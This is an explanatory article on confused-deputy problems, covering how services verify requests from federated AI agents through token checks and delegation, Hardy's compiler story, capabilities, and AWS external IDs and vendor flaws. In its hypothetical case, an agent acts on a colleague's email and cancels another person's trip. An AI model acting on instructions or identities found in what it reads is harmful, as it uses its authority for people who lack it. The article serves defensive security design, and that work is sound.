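# Confused-deputy problems in federated AI agents: how a receiving service verifies who and what is behind a request

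## Tokens, claims and acting for someone else

A confused deputy is a program that has authority and is induced to use it for someone who lacks it. The name comes from a 1988 story about a compiler. The problem has returned with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses which outside services to call and what to ask of them. An agent often runs on one company's platform, works for a second company and sends its requests to a third. The third company's software, the receiving service, then has to establish who is making the request and whether to act on it.

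Suppose that Marlow, an engineering firm, rents an AI agent from a platform called Fernhill to look after staff travel. The agent's name is trip-desk. One morning it sends a request to Larkspur, a booking service that Marlow uses: cancel trip 4471, for Alice. Larkspur's software can cancel any booking in its database, so ability is not the issue. Its operators may want to know up to five things about what lies behind the request:

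- the platform: whether the request came from Fernhill's systems or from a stranger's laptop;
- the customer organisation, or tenant: Fernhill has many customers, and only Marlow's agents have any business with Marlow's trips;
- the agent: Marlow may run several, and the one that files expense reports should not cancel flights;
- the person: whether Alice asked, or a colleague did, or nobody;
- the task: what Alice asked for and within what limits, since leave to cancel one trip is not leave to cancel the next.

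The action determines how many of these matter. A timetable lookup needs none, and a monthly invoice needs only the tenant. Cancelling a named employee's trip seems to need the person and probably the task.

An agent's task is harder to define than that of older software, which acts on clicks and completed forms. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, notes that such actions are a clear and auditable grant of intent. An agent may instead work from a forwarded email thread, or from a scanned invoice and a spoken instruction, and has to infer how far the user's permission goes.

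### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may do what it asks. Larkspur can verify that trip-desk is calling and still have good reason to refuse. It can also have a sensible rule, such as "travellers may cancel their own trips", but be unable to apply it because it cannot tell whether the traveller is involved.

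South treats authorisation as the central question for any service, with authentication establishing who is behind the request. When an agent acts for a user, the agent software has to authenticate as a trusted client. The user also has to authenticate, and there has to be a record of which permissions they meant to delegate. Authenticating the agent does not establish who the user is or what they permitted.

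OAuth is a framework for giving an application limited access to somebody's data. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), still a draft in October 2026, gives the example of a bank customer who wants a financial management service to see her transaction history without learning her password. She signs in at the bank's authorisation server and approves the access. That server then issues the financial service an access token, a credential that represents a limited permission. The service presents the token to the server that holds her records, which checks it and responds. The token's scope limits what the service can do. With a read-only scope, for example, it cannot change anything. The authorisation server applies the access policy when it creates the token, so the server with the records may only need to validate it. Hardt and colleagues stress that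 OAuth is "an authorization protocol, not an authentication protocol". Signing users in requires an addition such as OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth.

### Why a service accepts an outside issuer

Larkspur has no accounts for Fernhill's agents, and its operators would rather not manage passwords for them. In a federation they do not have to, because Larkspur can accept identities vouched for by an outside issuer that its operators have chosen to trust.

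The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes detailed rules for such arrangements in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, 2025). The rules cover people who sign in to online services, but most of the logic also applies to software. The chapter of general rules, *Common Federation Requirements*, treats the trust agreement, the exchange of keys and the protocol that delivers a statement about a particular user as separate parts.

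The trust agreement sets out which statements the receiving service will accept. Under NIST's rules, the service trusts the identity provider to authenticate users and represent their attributes accurately, while the provider trusts the service to use those attributes only for the stated purpose. Every agreement must also define which accounts it covers. Larkspur could agree to accept Fernhill's statements about agents that work for Larkspur's own corporate customers, but not its statements about people or anything else. Authorisation stays with Larkspur in any case, since the guidelines don't cover access control.

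Keys make the agreement enforceable. An issuer signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check its signatures but not to create them. The receiving service often stores a web address controlled by the issuer and fetches the current public keys from there. NIST requires an authenticated, protected channel for this transfer. The issuer can easily replace a key by publishing a new one at the same address, where its partners pick it up. However, anyone who controls the content at that address can publish their own key and sign as the issuer.

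Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, a manual for customers whose programs call the company's Claude models, describes how Anthropic, as the receiving service, verifies those programs. The customer registers an issuer under the exact name that appears in its tokens and specifies where its public keys come from. Anthropic can discover the keys through the issuer's own address or fetch them from a separate one, or the customer can upload them if the issuer is not reachable from the public internet. The customer then writes a rule that ties this issuer, plus certain claims, to one named account. The rule must contain at least one condition on the subject or on other claims, because a large issuer signs tokens for many programs and the customer wants to admit only a few. When a program presents its token, Anthropic checks it against the keys and the rule. If both checks pass, the program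 receives an Anthropic token, valid for at most an hour by default. The manual warns that this sign-in method is "only as strong as the upstream identity provider".

### One token, five checks

Statements in a federation often travel as JSON Web Tokens, or JWTs (the suggested pronunciation is "jot"). Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, defined the format. A signed token has a header, a set of claims and a signature, each encoded in characters that are safe in a web address, with full stops between them. The encoding hides nothing, and anyone who holds the token can read it. Fernhill might attach the following token to trip-desk's request, decoded here:

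```
Header:     { "alg": "ES256", "kid": "key-7" }

Claims:     { "iss": "fernhill",
              "aud": "larkspur",
              "sub": "marlow/trip-desk",
              "exp": 1796465100 }

Signature:  a value computed from the header and the claims
            with Fernhill's private key
```

The header identifies the signing algorithm and the key. The claims give the issuer, usually as a web address, along with the audience, the subject and the expiry time. The expiry time is in seconds since the start of 1970 and corresponds to 10:05 UTC on 5 December 2026. Alice does not appear in the token; her name is in the request body, next to the trip number.

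The signature check succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly this header and these claims, and nobody has altered them since. It does not show that the claims are true. Examples in the JWT standard illustrate this. Jones and colleagues print a token from an issuer named "joe" with a claim that grants root status, the highest level of access on a computer, and protect it with a secret key. Later they print the same claims in an unsecured token, which is also a well-formed JWT, although it gives its algorithm as "none" and has an empty signature.

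*JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026), a draft update of the security advice for JWTs, reports that some libraries took the algorithm from the token's own header and accepted tokens with no signature. It recommends that the receiving service decide which algorithms to permit for each issuer, regardless of what the header contains.

A valid signature shows that someone signed the token with a particular key, and the issuer check ties that key to a name. Anybody can generate a pair of keys, write "fernhill" in the issuer claim and sign the result, so Sheffer and colleagues require the service to confirm that the key belongs to the issuer and to reject the token otherwise. The service cannot rely on the token itself for this confirmation. Some headers carry a web address for the keys, and a service that followed any such address would check a forgery against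 the forger's own key. The draft advises matching these addresses against a list of permitted ones. A token that passes came from Fernhill, or at least from someone with Fernhill's key, but the check does not establish whether Fernhill is a good authority on the matter in question.

The audience check shows that Fernhill made the token for Larkspur. Suppose trip-desk also books rooms with a hotel chain. Without an audience claim, the hotel chain could present the token it received to Larkspur and pass for trip-desk. Sheffer and colleagues call this a substitution attack. Under their draft, an issuer must include an audience if its tokens go, or may later go, to more than one service, and each service must reject a token that has no audience or was made for a different one. The looser 2015 standard made the audience, issuer, subject and expiry claims optional and left each application to decide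 which it required, so a JWT can be valid under that standard without any of them. Even the right audience does not limit what the caller may do at Larkspur. Trip-desk's token would pass the audience check whether the request was to cancel one Marlow trip or all of them.

Expiry limits how long the issuer's statement counts, though the JWT standard allows some leeway for clocks that disagree, usually no more than a few minutes. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so a thief who copies trip-desk's token at 10:01 has four minutes to use it. Likewise, if Marlow dismisses the agent at 10:01, the token doesn't reflect the dismissal and remains valid until it expires. A unique token number, the optional "jti" claim, allows the service to refuse a second use. Anthropic refuses reuse by default when a workload's identity token carries this claim.

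The subject check identifies the party that the token is about, here Marlow's trip-desk. Another platform may also have a customer called Marlow with an agent called trip-desk, so a subject is meaningful only in combination with its issuer. NIST calls it imperative that a service never process a subject identifier without taking account of who issued it, and Sheffer and colleagues likewise tell services to validate the pair. Validating the pair lets Larkspur identify the agent, but not the party whose instructions the agent is following.

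### Delegation and impersonation

Fernhill could put Alice into the token, and there is more than one way to do it. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard for trading one token for another, distinguish delegation from impersonation. When trip-desk impersonates Alice, the token has Alice as its subject and need not mention the agent. As far as the receiving service can tell, it is dealing with Alice. When Alice delegates to trip-desk, the agent keeps an identity of its own and the token shows both parties, the user as the subject and the agent in an actor claim:

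```
"sub": "marlow/alice",
"act": { "sub": "marlow/trip-desk" }
```

Under impersonation, Larkspur cannot enforce a rule that agents may cancel trips but not book new ones, and its logs will record that Alice cancelled trip 4471 herself. If she later denies it, Larkspur cannot tell from the logs whether she or her agent did it. South found in 2025 that agents often act indistinguishably from their users, and argued for delegation instead of impersonation. Delegation can also involve a chain of actors, with one actor claim nested inside another. Under the token exchange standard, the receiving service then bases its access decision on the top-level claims and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as information only.

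The subject was the agent in Fernhill's first token and is Alice in this one, so Larkspur has to know which convention applies. The JWT standard also requires software to ignore claims it does not understand, unless the application has rules to the contrary. A service that does not recognize the actor claim will therefore ignore it and treat a delegated request as Alice's own. The service then processes the issuer's signed delegation as an impersonation, with no error on either side. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual proposal, McGuinness (2026) observes that existing standards provide the actor claim but no consistent way of using it across different kinds of token.

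### Proven and asserted identity

A token's signature proves only that the issuer made a statement, so a signed token containing Alice's name does not show that she asked for anything. The statement deserves belief only if the issuer was in a position to know whether it was true. In the JWT standard, Jones and colleagues define a claim as information "asserted about a subject" and caution that a service cannot rely on a token's contents in a trust decision unless they are cryptographically secured and bound to the context of that decision.

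An identity is proven if the receiving service can verify it through an issuer it trusts for that kind of statement, and asserted if the service knows it only because the caller stated it. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which kinds of statement to trust an issuer for. Fernhill runs trip-desk, named it and keeps the list of tenants, so it has first-hand knowledge of the agent and the customer the agent serves. But its knowledge of Alice depends on what happened before it signed.

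Alice may have signed in to Fernhill through Marlow's staff login and typed the request in that session. Fernhill is then passing on what Marlow's login system established, much like what NIST calls a federation proxy, which accepts one provider's statement and issues its own. NIST requires the proxy to name itself as the issuer, and rates the whole connection no higher than its lowest-rated link. Or the request may have come from a chat account with the display name "Alice", in which case Fernhill knows what name the chat service reported. Or the language model may have read "Alice wants 4471 cancelled" in an email and entered "Alice" in a field, in which case Fernhill knows only that its model produced the name.

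The claims in the signed token could be identical in all three cases, so Larkspur cannot tell the cases apart by examining the token. It can do so only if its agreement with Fernhill specifies what the user's name in a token means and what Fernhill does before putting it there. Without that, a name taken from an email is still an asserted identity, even though the token is signed.

Larkspur's proof also depends on its decision to trust Fernhill. If Fernhill's list of tenants is wrong, or someone has stolen its key, Larkspur's checks will all succeed and its conclusion will be false.

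Fernhill's token proves the platform, the tenant and the agent behind Trip-desk's original request. The request names Alice only in its body, so the receiving service has only the agent's word for the traveller and the trip number. A developer might confuse what is proven with what is claimed, because the software reports a single result, "token valid", and the request arrives as a single message.

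Now suppose that Bob, a colleague with no say over Alice's travel, writes to trip-desk that Alice wants trip 4471 cancelled. Trip-desk sends a request with a valid signature, issuer, audience, expiry and subject, and Larkspur cancels the trip. Trip-desk is a confused deputy because it used the authority Marlow gave it to cancel a trip for Bob, who had no such authority. Whether Larkspur is one too depends on its own rule. If it agreed with Marlow that trip-desk may cancel any Marlow trip, it did what it agreed to do, and the mistake lies between Marlow and its agent. If its rule was that travellers may cancel their own trips, Larkspur is also a confused deputy, because it applied that rule to a name the agent supplied.

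Larkspur would need a statement about Alice from a party that had authenticated her, or a confirmation from Alice through an account she already holds with Larkspur; stronger cryptography on the same token would not help. If Larkspur can get neither the statement nor the confirmation, Marlow could limit trip-desk's permissions, for instance by letting it propose a cancellation but not carry it out.

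## Hardy's compiler: the original confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is a three-page account of an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy says the accident happened about eleven years earlier and calls his account "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed. Everything happened on one machine, with no tokens and no outside issuer. The operating system was in the position of the receiving service because it decided whether to open the files that programs requested.

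Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers ran it by typing "RUN (SYSX)FORT" and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to STAT, a file in SYSX whose name was hard-coded in the compiler. To let the compiler write there, Tymshare's staff gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in its home directory, SYSX.

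The billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. Since the compiler had the licence and BILL was in its home directory, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

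Every access check passed. The customer had permission to run the compiler and to choose an output file, and the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. If the customer had tried to open BILL directly, the operating system would have checked the customer's permissions and refused, but it let the compiler open the file because the compiler's own permission was enough.

### Two masters

The compiler, which in Hardy's phrase "serves two masters", had authority from two sources. It took on the customer's permissions when the customer ran it, and it had the licence from Tymshare. The programmers meant it to use the licence for statistics and the customer's permissions for debugging output, but a request to open a file could not specify which applied.

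| File the compiler opens | Who chose the file | Authority the programmers intended | Authority that allowed the write |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STAT | Tymshare's programmers | The licence | The licence |
| A customer's own file | The customer | The customer's | The customer's |
| BILL | The customer | The customer's | The licence |

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, where doors open by themselves for anyone deemed worthy. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file by name without presenting a particular credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the permissions the program has.

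Names are the other half of the problem. The customer needed no permission to type "(SYSX)BILL", and the compiler's permission to write to BILL came from elsewhere. Miller and colleagues argue that a program is likely to become a confused deputy when it receives the name of a resource separately from the authority to use it and then combines the two. The trip number in trip-desk's request to Larkspur is such a name, since Bob can type 4471 without any right to Alice's trip.

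### The repairs Hardy considered

Hardy considers the rules the compiler could use to check a file name before using it, and rejects each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the debugging code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. Refusing only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

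Hardy argues that the debugging code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added the licence. To notice the problem, the staff would have had to check every place where the compiler wrote a file, and even then it was unclear how to fix the code. The operating system's rules were no easier to fix. New clauses that let programs open more files created holes in programs that had been secure, and new restrictions broke programs that had worked. The last version of the rule for opening a file that Hardy wrote down had fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

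If Tymshare had let the compiler write to no file in SYSX except STAT, BILL would have been safe, but a customer could still have named STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics. Hardy warns anyone attempting a solution without capabilities that STAT needs protection too. Access lists, which record who may use each file, have the same problem because STAT's list has to include the compiler but cannot show for whom the compiler is writing. *ACLs don't* claims more generally that access lists cannot give correct decisions once more than two parties are involved, because the necessary information is lost as messages pass between them.

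In many later versions of the story, the compiler writes the billing file itself, so it needs access to BILL anyway. Miller and colleagues, who tell it this way, note the change and consider the point the same, but the simplified version answers the objection about the broad licence more quickly.

Tymshare adopted one repair, a new system call that let a program "switch hats" by selecting one of its two authorities before opening a file. The compiler could now open the debugging file on the customer's authority alone, so a request that named BILL as that file would fail. This addressed the actual fault, but some applications turned out to need more than two authorities, and the system had other kinds of permission besides access to files. Hardy reports that there was no obvious way to generalise the call, and that the changes spread through the system.

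### One reference for the name and the permission

Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that identifies an object and grants the right to use it in a certain way, such as reading or writing. A program cannot make a capability just by naming an object. It has to create the object or receive the capability from a party that already has it. *Object Capabilities* (Heiser, 2026), a set of lecture slides, describes one common design, in which the operating system's kernel keeps a list of capabilities for each running program. The program can refer to entries in its list but cannot alter them.

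With capabilities, the Tymshare example runs as follows:

1. When the staff install the compiler, they give it a capability to write to STAT.
2. The customer starts the compiler and hands it a capability to write to the file that is to receive the debugging output.
3. The compiler writes statistics through the capability from Tymshare and debugging output through the one from the customer.

A customer who wants to overwrite BILL has no capability for it, so they can't pass one to the compiler. The compiler needs no rule about directories or sensitive names because it never handles a file name. Someone with legitimate access to SYSX can still pass a capability for a file there, which is the case where the check on directory names failed.

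An ordinary Unix system allows a similar arrangement. UT Austin's slide set *The Confused Deputy* describes a separate launcher program with limited authority that opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, a number that stands for an open file. The compiler then writes to the descriptor without choosing or opening the file. Miller and colleagues regard Unix file descriptors as nearly equivalent to capabilities, although an access list controls the channel programs use to pass them to each other.

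### What capabilities leave unsolved

Capabilities are hard to retrofit. Hardy observed that some systems had added them to their traditional mechanisms and at times got more of the combined disadvantages than of the advantages. A compiler that receives capabilities but can also open files by name can still reach BILL the old way. Hardy concluded that capabilities had to be the foundation of a system, as in KeyKOS, the operating system his company had built. He also found that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, though he was not a neutral judge. Linux has a feature called "capabilities", but Heiser points out that these divide up the administrator's powers and do not refer to particular objects, so they do not solve the compiler's problem.

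Capabilities can also be hard to revoke, as Heiser notes, when programs can copy them like any other data. Revocation is easy if the operating system keeps the lists. Miller and colleagues describe a general method in which the owner hands out access to an intermediary that forwards messages to the resource. When the owner switches off the forwarding, the recipient keeps the capability but can no longer use it to reach the resource, and neither can anyone the recipient has passed it to.

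Even in a capability system, a programmer can write a deputy that misuses its capabilities. In the mailing-list discussion *Confused deputy*, Karp (2026) asked whether anyone had proved that such systems rule out the problem. William Leslie replied that a deputy can put its own capabilities in a table and let the client choose one, which brings back the compiler's mistake. Mark Miller, who co-wrote the 2003 paper, answered that a deputy is safe if it identifies resources only through capabilities, but he called this a severe restriction that many normal deputies would not meet. He expected most of them to be safe anyway, though this argument could not prove it.

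*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) models programs as sequences of commands that run with different levels of authority, with an attacker controlling one of the commands. It defines a program as free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every location the attacker wants to change, the attacker either cannot influence the final value or could have written that value there directly.

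Capabilities stop the attack on BILL in this model because the attacker cannot obtain a reference to a protected location and pass it on, but they do not stop an attack in which the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker influences what it writes. In one example, a privileged program reads a value from a location the attacker can write to and copies it into a protected location. Rajani and colleagues compare this to an attacker who corrupts a database through the web server in front of it. At Tymshare, a customer with no access to STAT could likewise have skewed the statistics by compiling a thousand unusual programs.

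Capabilities do prevent all such attacks if privileged code never holds a reference to anything the attacker wants to change but cannot write to. But a compiler under that rule could not keep statistics, and Rajani and colleagues concede that their restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Their alternative is to track provenance by labeling each value according to the least trusted source that influenced it, and to block a write if that source ranks too low for the destination. The complete version prevents every attack in their model, but it has more runtime overhead and also stops some harmless programs. Some influence is also legitimate. A customer's bill, for example, should depend on the size of the submitted program, so the designer has to mark the billing step as an exception.

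### A formal definition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define a confused deputy in terms of a set of permissions, R. The pair (a, b) belongs to R if a has permission to access b. An authenticated user gives an agent a task, and the agent takes an action that accesses some target. The agent is a confused deputy if

```
(user, target)  ∉ R      the user lacks permission
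(agent, target) ∈ R      the agent has it
```

In their example, a user asks an agent to "show me all employee salaries". The user does not have permission to access the human resources database, but the agent does, for administrative work. If the agent runs the query, it uses its own permission when it should use the user's. In the Tymshare case, the customer corresponds to the user, the compiler to the agent and BILL to the target. R did not contain the pair (customer, BILL), but the licence added (compiler, BILL).

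The definition does not depend on what the deputy believed or whether the user meant to deceive it. The employee may have asked about salaries in good faith. Miller said in the 2026 discussion that the attack "has nothing to do with confusing the deputy".

Read literally, though, the test also counts the compiler's write to STAT as a violation. The customer had no permission to write there, the compiler did, and the customer caused the write by running the compiler. *Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) narrows a nearly identical definition. Under the narrower version, a deputy is confused if it applies its authority to a target that the request designated, for an action the requester had no right to bring about. The write to STAT is then allowed, because the compiler chose that target itself. So is a payment service moving money at a customer's request, because the customer is entitled to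 cause the payment despite being unable to operate the bank's systems. The write to BILL and the salary query remain violations.

Gallo's narrower test fits ordinary practice better, since deputies exist largely to do things their users cannot do directly. If an employer lets any employee ask an agent for the average salary, the agent must read a database that is closed to the employee. The literal test would forbid that query even though the employer's policy allows it. But Gallo's test requires a record of what each user may cause the deputy to do, and a reliable way to distinguish requested actions from the deputy's own. Gallo concedes that a manipulated program could pass off a requested action as its own, and leaves that problem to future work. The test also excludes attacks in which the user influences only the content of a write, which Rajani and colleagues count as confused-deputy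 attacks.

Siu and colleagues limit their framework to one agent acting for one authenticated user, and do not specify how one agent passes authority to another. Tymshare's operating system met the requirement for an authenticated user, because it could identify the customer who had started the compiler and could have checked that customer's permission to write to BILL. Larkspur could not do the same, since it had only trip-desk's claim that Alice was the user.

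## Cloud roles lent to outside vendors: Amazon's external ID

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage, and many of its customers hire outside vendors to work inside their accounts on tasks such as tracking spending, collecting logs or looking for insecure settings. A vendor usually runs the same software for all its customers, so it holds authority from many parties, whereas Hardy's compiler held authority from two. AWS, the receiving service, can easily authenticate the vendor, but it also needs to know which customer the vendor is working for.

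### How a customer lends a role

AWS recommends that a customer give a vendor access through a role, a set of permissions in the customer's account that another party can take on temporarily. If the customer instead created a user for the vendor and handed over its permanent key, the vendor would have to store the key, and a thief could use it until somebody deactivated it. The role's permission policy lists what the holder may do, such as read billing data. Its trust policy specifies who may take on the role, in this case the vendor's AWS account, identified by number.

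To start work, the vendor's software calls the AWS operation AssumeRole with the role's Amazon Resource Name (ARN), an identifier made up mainly of the customer's account number and the role's name. AWS verifies that the call comes from the vendor's account, checks the trust policy and returns temporary credentials. The credentials last at most twelve hours, according to Datadog Security Labs' *A SaaS provider's guide to securely integrating with customers' AWS accounts* (2024).

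### Two customers, one vendor

AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes how this arrangement can fail. With two customers, A and B, it goes as follows:

1. A creates a role that trusts the vendor and gives the vendor the role's ARN.
2. B signs up with the same vendor and enters A's ARN as if the role were its own.
3. The vendor asks AWS for the role. AWS authenticates the vendor, finds its account in the trust policy and issues credentials.
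4. The vendor works in A's account and delivers the results to B.

B can do this because ARNs are not secret. They appear in documentation and screenshots, and some vendors tell every customer to use the same role name, so only the account number varies.

As at Tymshare, every access check passes. B supplies a name and the vendor supplies the authority. AWS verifies the vendor's identity, but the request contains nothing about the tenant, so AWS can't tell that the name and the authority came from different places. The damage depends on the vendor's product. B might see A's security settings or, if the product repairs faults automatically, change them.

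### A value for each customer

AWS's remedy is the external ID. The vendor assigns each customer a unique value, say 12345 for A and 67890 for B, and A adds a condition to the trust policy:

```
"Principal": { "AWS": "<the vendor's account number>" },
"Action":    "sts:AssumeRole",
"Condition": { "StringEquals": { "sts:ExternalId": "12345" } }
```

The vendor's software then includes the requesting customer's external ID in every AssumeRole call. If B submits A's ARN, the vendor sends it with B's ID, 67890. A's role requires 12345, so AWS refuses the call.

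This is similar to Tymshare's "switch hats" call, but the compiler had only two authorities to choose from, while a vendor can have as many external IDs as it has customers.

AWS only compares two strings and does not interpret 12345. Its documentation says the external ID lets the caller "assert the circumstances in which they are operating". The tenant is an asserted identity, since AWS has only the vendor's word for it. The assertion is still useful because it comes from the vendor rather than from B. An honest vendor needs only a way to state which customer it is serving, but a dishonest one could send 12345 at any time.

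The vendor therefore has to know who its customer is. NCC Group's *Demystifying AWS’ AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId* (2019) describes the general problem as showing the role's owner on whose behalf the vendor is calling, and requires the vendor to authenticate its customer before it assumes the role. If B logs in to the vendor's website with A's stolen password, the vendor will send A's external ID, 12345, and AWS will accept it. The external ID also does not distinguish between A's employees, or between one job and another, so a request from an intern carries the same value as a request from the head of finance.

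### Who sets the value, and who may see it

AWS's documentation states that the external ID "is not intended to be a 'secret'", and anyone with permission to view the role can read it. If the vendor follows the rules, B gains nothing by learning A's external ID. B cannot make the vendor send it, and B cannot use it with AWS directly because A's trust policy admits only the vendor's account.

This protection depends on the vendor controlling the external ID. In *Securely Using External ID for Accessing AWS Accounts Owned by Others*, AWS's guidance for vendors, Dileepan and McDowell describe how it can fail. If customers can supply their own external ID, B can enter A's ARN and A's ID, and the vendor will pass on a matching pair. The same happens if the vendor generates the ID but lets customers edit it later. If A and B have the same ID, B needs only A's ARN. Customers who choose their IDs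 independently can't rule out a duplicate, which is another reason for the vendor to choose them.

The security firm Praetorian disagrees with AWS about whether the external ID is a secret. Praetorian's *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors* advises vendors to treat the ID like a private key and keep it out of their logs. One reason is that many vendors let customers set the value, in which case B may be stopped only by not knowing A's ID. That is a good reason to choose a value nobody can guess, but the vendor's mistake is letting customers set it at all. Praetorian's other reason applies even to careful vendors. Some web server flaws let an outsider send requests through the server, and the ARN and external ID together might then be enough to gain access to the role. AWS's position is not entirely consistent. Its page says the ID is not a secret, but also describes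 it as known only to the customer and the vendor, and warns against guessable values. Both AWS and Praetorian recommend a long random string.

Only the customer can add the external ID condition to the trust policy. If A leaves it out, AWS admits the vendor whatever external ID it sends, so the vendor's connection test succeeds even though A has no protection. Dileepan and McDowell therefore advise vendors to try each new role without an external ID and to reject the role if the attempt succeeds. Datadog Security Labs suggests repeating the test on a schedule, because customers edit their roles.

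### How often vendors got it wrong

Praetorian's survey, published in June 2020, covered 90 vendors that used roles and left out those that accepted only permanent keys. At 37% of these vendors, the web interface mishandled the external ID. Some vendors had not understood its purpose, while others protected the value in the form for adding an account but not in the form for updating one. A further 15%, bringing the total to 52%, displayed the ID as fixed, but their servers accepted a different value if the tester altered the request.

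When testers managed to change an ID, they opened a second account with the vendor to check whether anything else blocked the attack. Many vendors did block it, by refusing to register an AWS account that another customer had already registered. Praetorian considers this a weak substitute, since a customer who tries a product and leaves may forget to delete the role. Someone else can then register the same AWS account with the vendor, and the role still gives the vendor access.

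The sample ranged from startups to billion-dollar companies, most of which sold cloud security services. It was not random, and Praetorian sells security testing. Sieira (2020) described the same research slightly differently in *SaaSpocalypse*, a conference talk two months later, reporting that half of 200 vendors accepted only permanent keys. Of the other half, 98% never checked whether the customer's role required the external ID.

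Praetorian found that vendors often made the ID editable to suit large customers, who had fifty or more AWS accounts and wanted one ID for all of them. An attacker who learns a shared ID from a test account can then use it against the account with the company's most sensitive data. AWS recommends a separate ID for each account.

These figures are from 2020, and Praetorian tried to contact every vendor it had found vulnerable, so some have probably fixed their software since. The closest later measurement is in Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024), which used data from thousands of organisations, all Datadog customers. Of the roles that trusted a known vendor, 2% did not require an external ID. This figure is not comparable with Praetorian's 52%, because Datadog examined customers' trust policies and Praetorian tested vendors' software. A role can require an external ID and still be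 open to B if the vendor lets B choose which ID to send. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) has no figure for external IDs.

The failure persisted after the survey. In February 2024, Brandon Evans and Eric Johnson reported a confused-deputy flaw in Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a product that inspects customers' cloud accounts, including those on AWS. Evans writes in *Cloud Vendor Integrations Gone Wrong* that Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Evans also points out that external IDs do not work when the vendor signs in with a token from an outside issuer, so the role has to check the token's claims instead.

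### A compromised vendor

An external ID offers little protection if someone breaks into the vendor. The vendor's logs contain the ARNs and external IDs of all its customers, as Praetorian notes, and an intruder with the vendor's authority can send any customer's ARN and matching external ID. The permission policy then limits the damage, but customers often grant broad permissions. Datadog's 2024 study found that 10% of vendor integrations could read all the data in the account or take over the account.

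Datadog Security Labs recommends that vendors keep the identity they use for customers' roles in a separate, closely monitored AWS account. Customers can also name that one identity in their trust policies instead of the vendor's whole account. The vendor can also request credentials with fewer permissions than the role allows, so a program that only reads bills can request credentials that allow nothing else, even if the customer's role also permits repairs. This is about as close as the arrangement comes to limiting access to a specific task, and it depends on the vendor choosing to restrict itself.

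### When the deputy is an AWS service

AWS's own services also act for many customers. CloudTrail, for example, records activity in one account and can write the logs to a storage bucket in another. To allow this, the bucket's owner adds CloudTrail to the bucket's access policy. But the policy then authorises CloudTrail regardless of who configured it, so a stranger who knows the bucket's name can set up CloudTrail in their own account and send its logs to that bucket.

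AWS's remedy resembles the external ID, except that nobody has to hand out values. When one of its services makes such a request, AWS attaches information about the account and the resource that the service is working for. The bucket's owner can test this information in a condition:

```
"Principal": { "Service": "cloudtrail.amazonaws.com" },
"Condition": { "StringEquals":
                 { "aws:SourceAccount": "111122223333" } }
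```

With aws:SourceAccount, the owner accepts only requests made on behalf of one account. The aws:SourceArn condition can restrict access to a single resource, such as one CloudTrail configuration. Two other conditions cover whole organisations or parts of them. The information these conditions check is more reliable than an external ID because AWS runs both the calling and receiving services and knows from its own records which account the resource belongs to. Not every service supports all four conditions, so AWS tells customers to check each service's documentation.

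The owner also has to write the condition. In *Breaking the Isolation*, Tamari and Luttwak (2021) showed that CloudTrail and two other AWS services could act on other customers' storage. They reported the flaws in November 2020, and AWS resolved them by late January 2021. As part of the repair, customers had to replace their existing access policies, and AWS sent them alerts. *Black Hat 2021*, from the researchers' company, Wiz, reports that five months after AWS corrected the policies, over 90% of the buckets surveyed for one of these services, Serverless Repository, were still vulnerable. Wiz cautions that its sample may not be representative.

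### The AppSync flaw

AWS can also put the check inside the deputy, which spares customers the work. It did so in AppSync, a service for building the interfaces that apps use to fetch data. A developer creates a role that trusts AppSync and registers it with a data source, such as a database. AppSync then assumes the role whenever the app needs the data. The standard trust policy named AppSync and had no condition, so AppSync could assume any such role, no matter which customer it was working for. To prevent misuse, AppSync compared the account number in the role's ARN with the developer's account at registration and rejected the role if they differed.

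Datadog Security Labs' *A confused deputy vulnerability in AWS AppSync* (2022) describes how this check failed. AppSync applied the account check only when the name of the role field had its normal capitalisation, but it also accepted requests that capitalised the name differently. By changing the capitalisation, the researchers could register roles from other accounts and have AppSync act through them. An attacker with the ARN of a role that trusted AppSync could have done whatever that role permitted, up to copying a company's entire database.

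Datadog reported the flaw on 1 September 2022. AWS reproduced it the next day and deployed a fix on 6 September, which Datadog confirmed. In its bulletin that November, AWS (2022) called the cause a "case-sensitivity parsing issue". AWS had searched its logs back to the service's launch and found that only the researcher's own accounts were involved. Customers would have had trouble detecting misuse from their own logs, which showed AppSync assuming a role meant for it.

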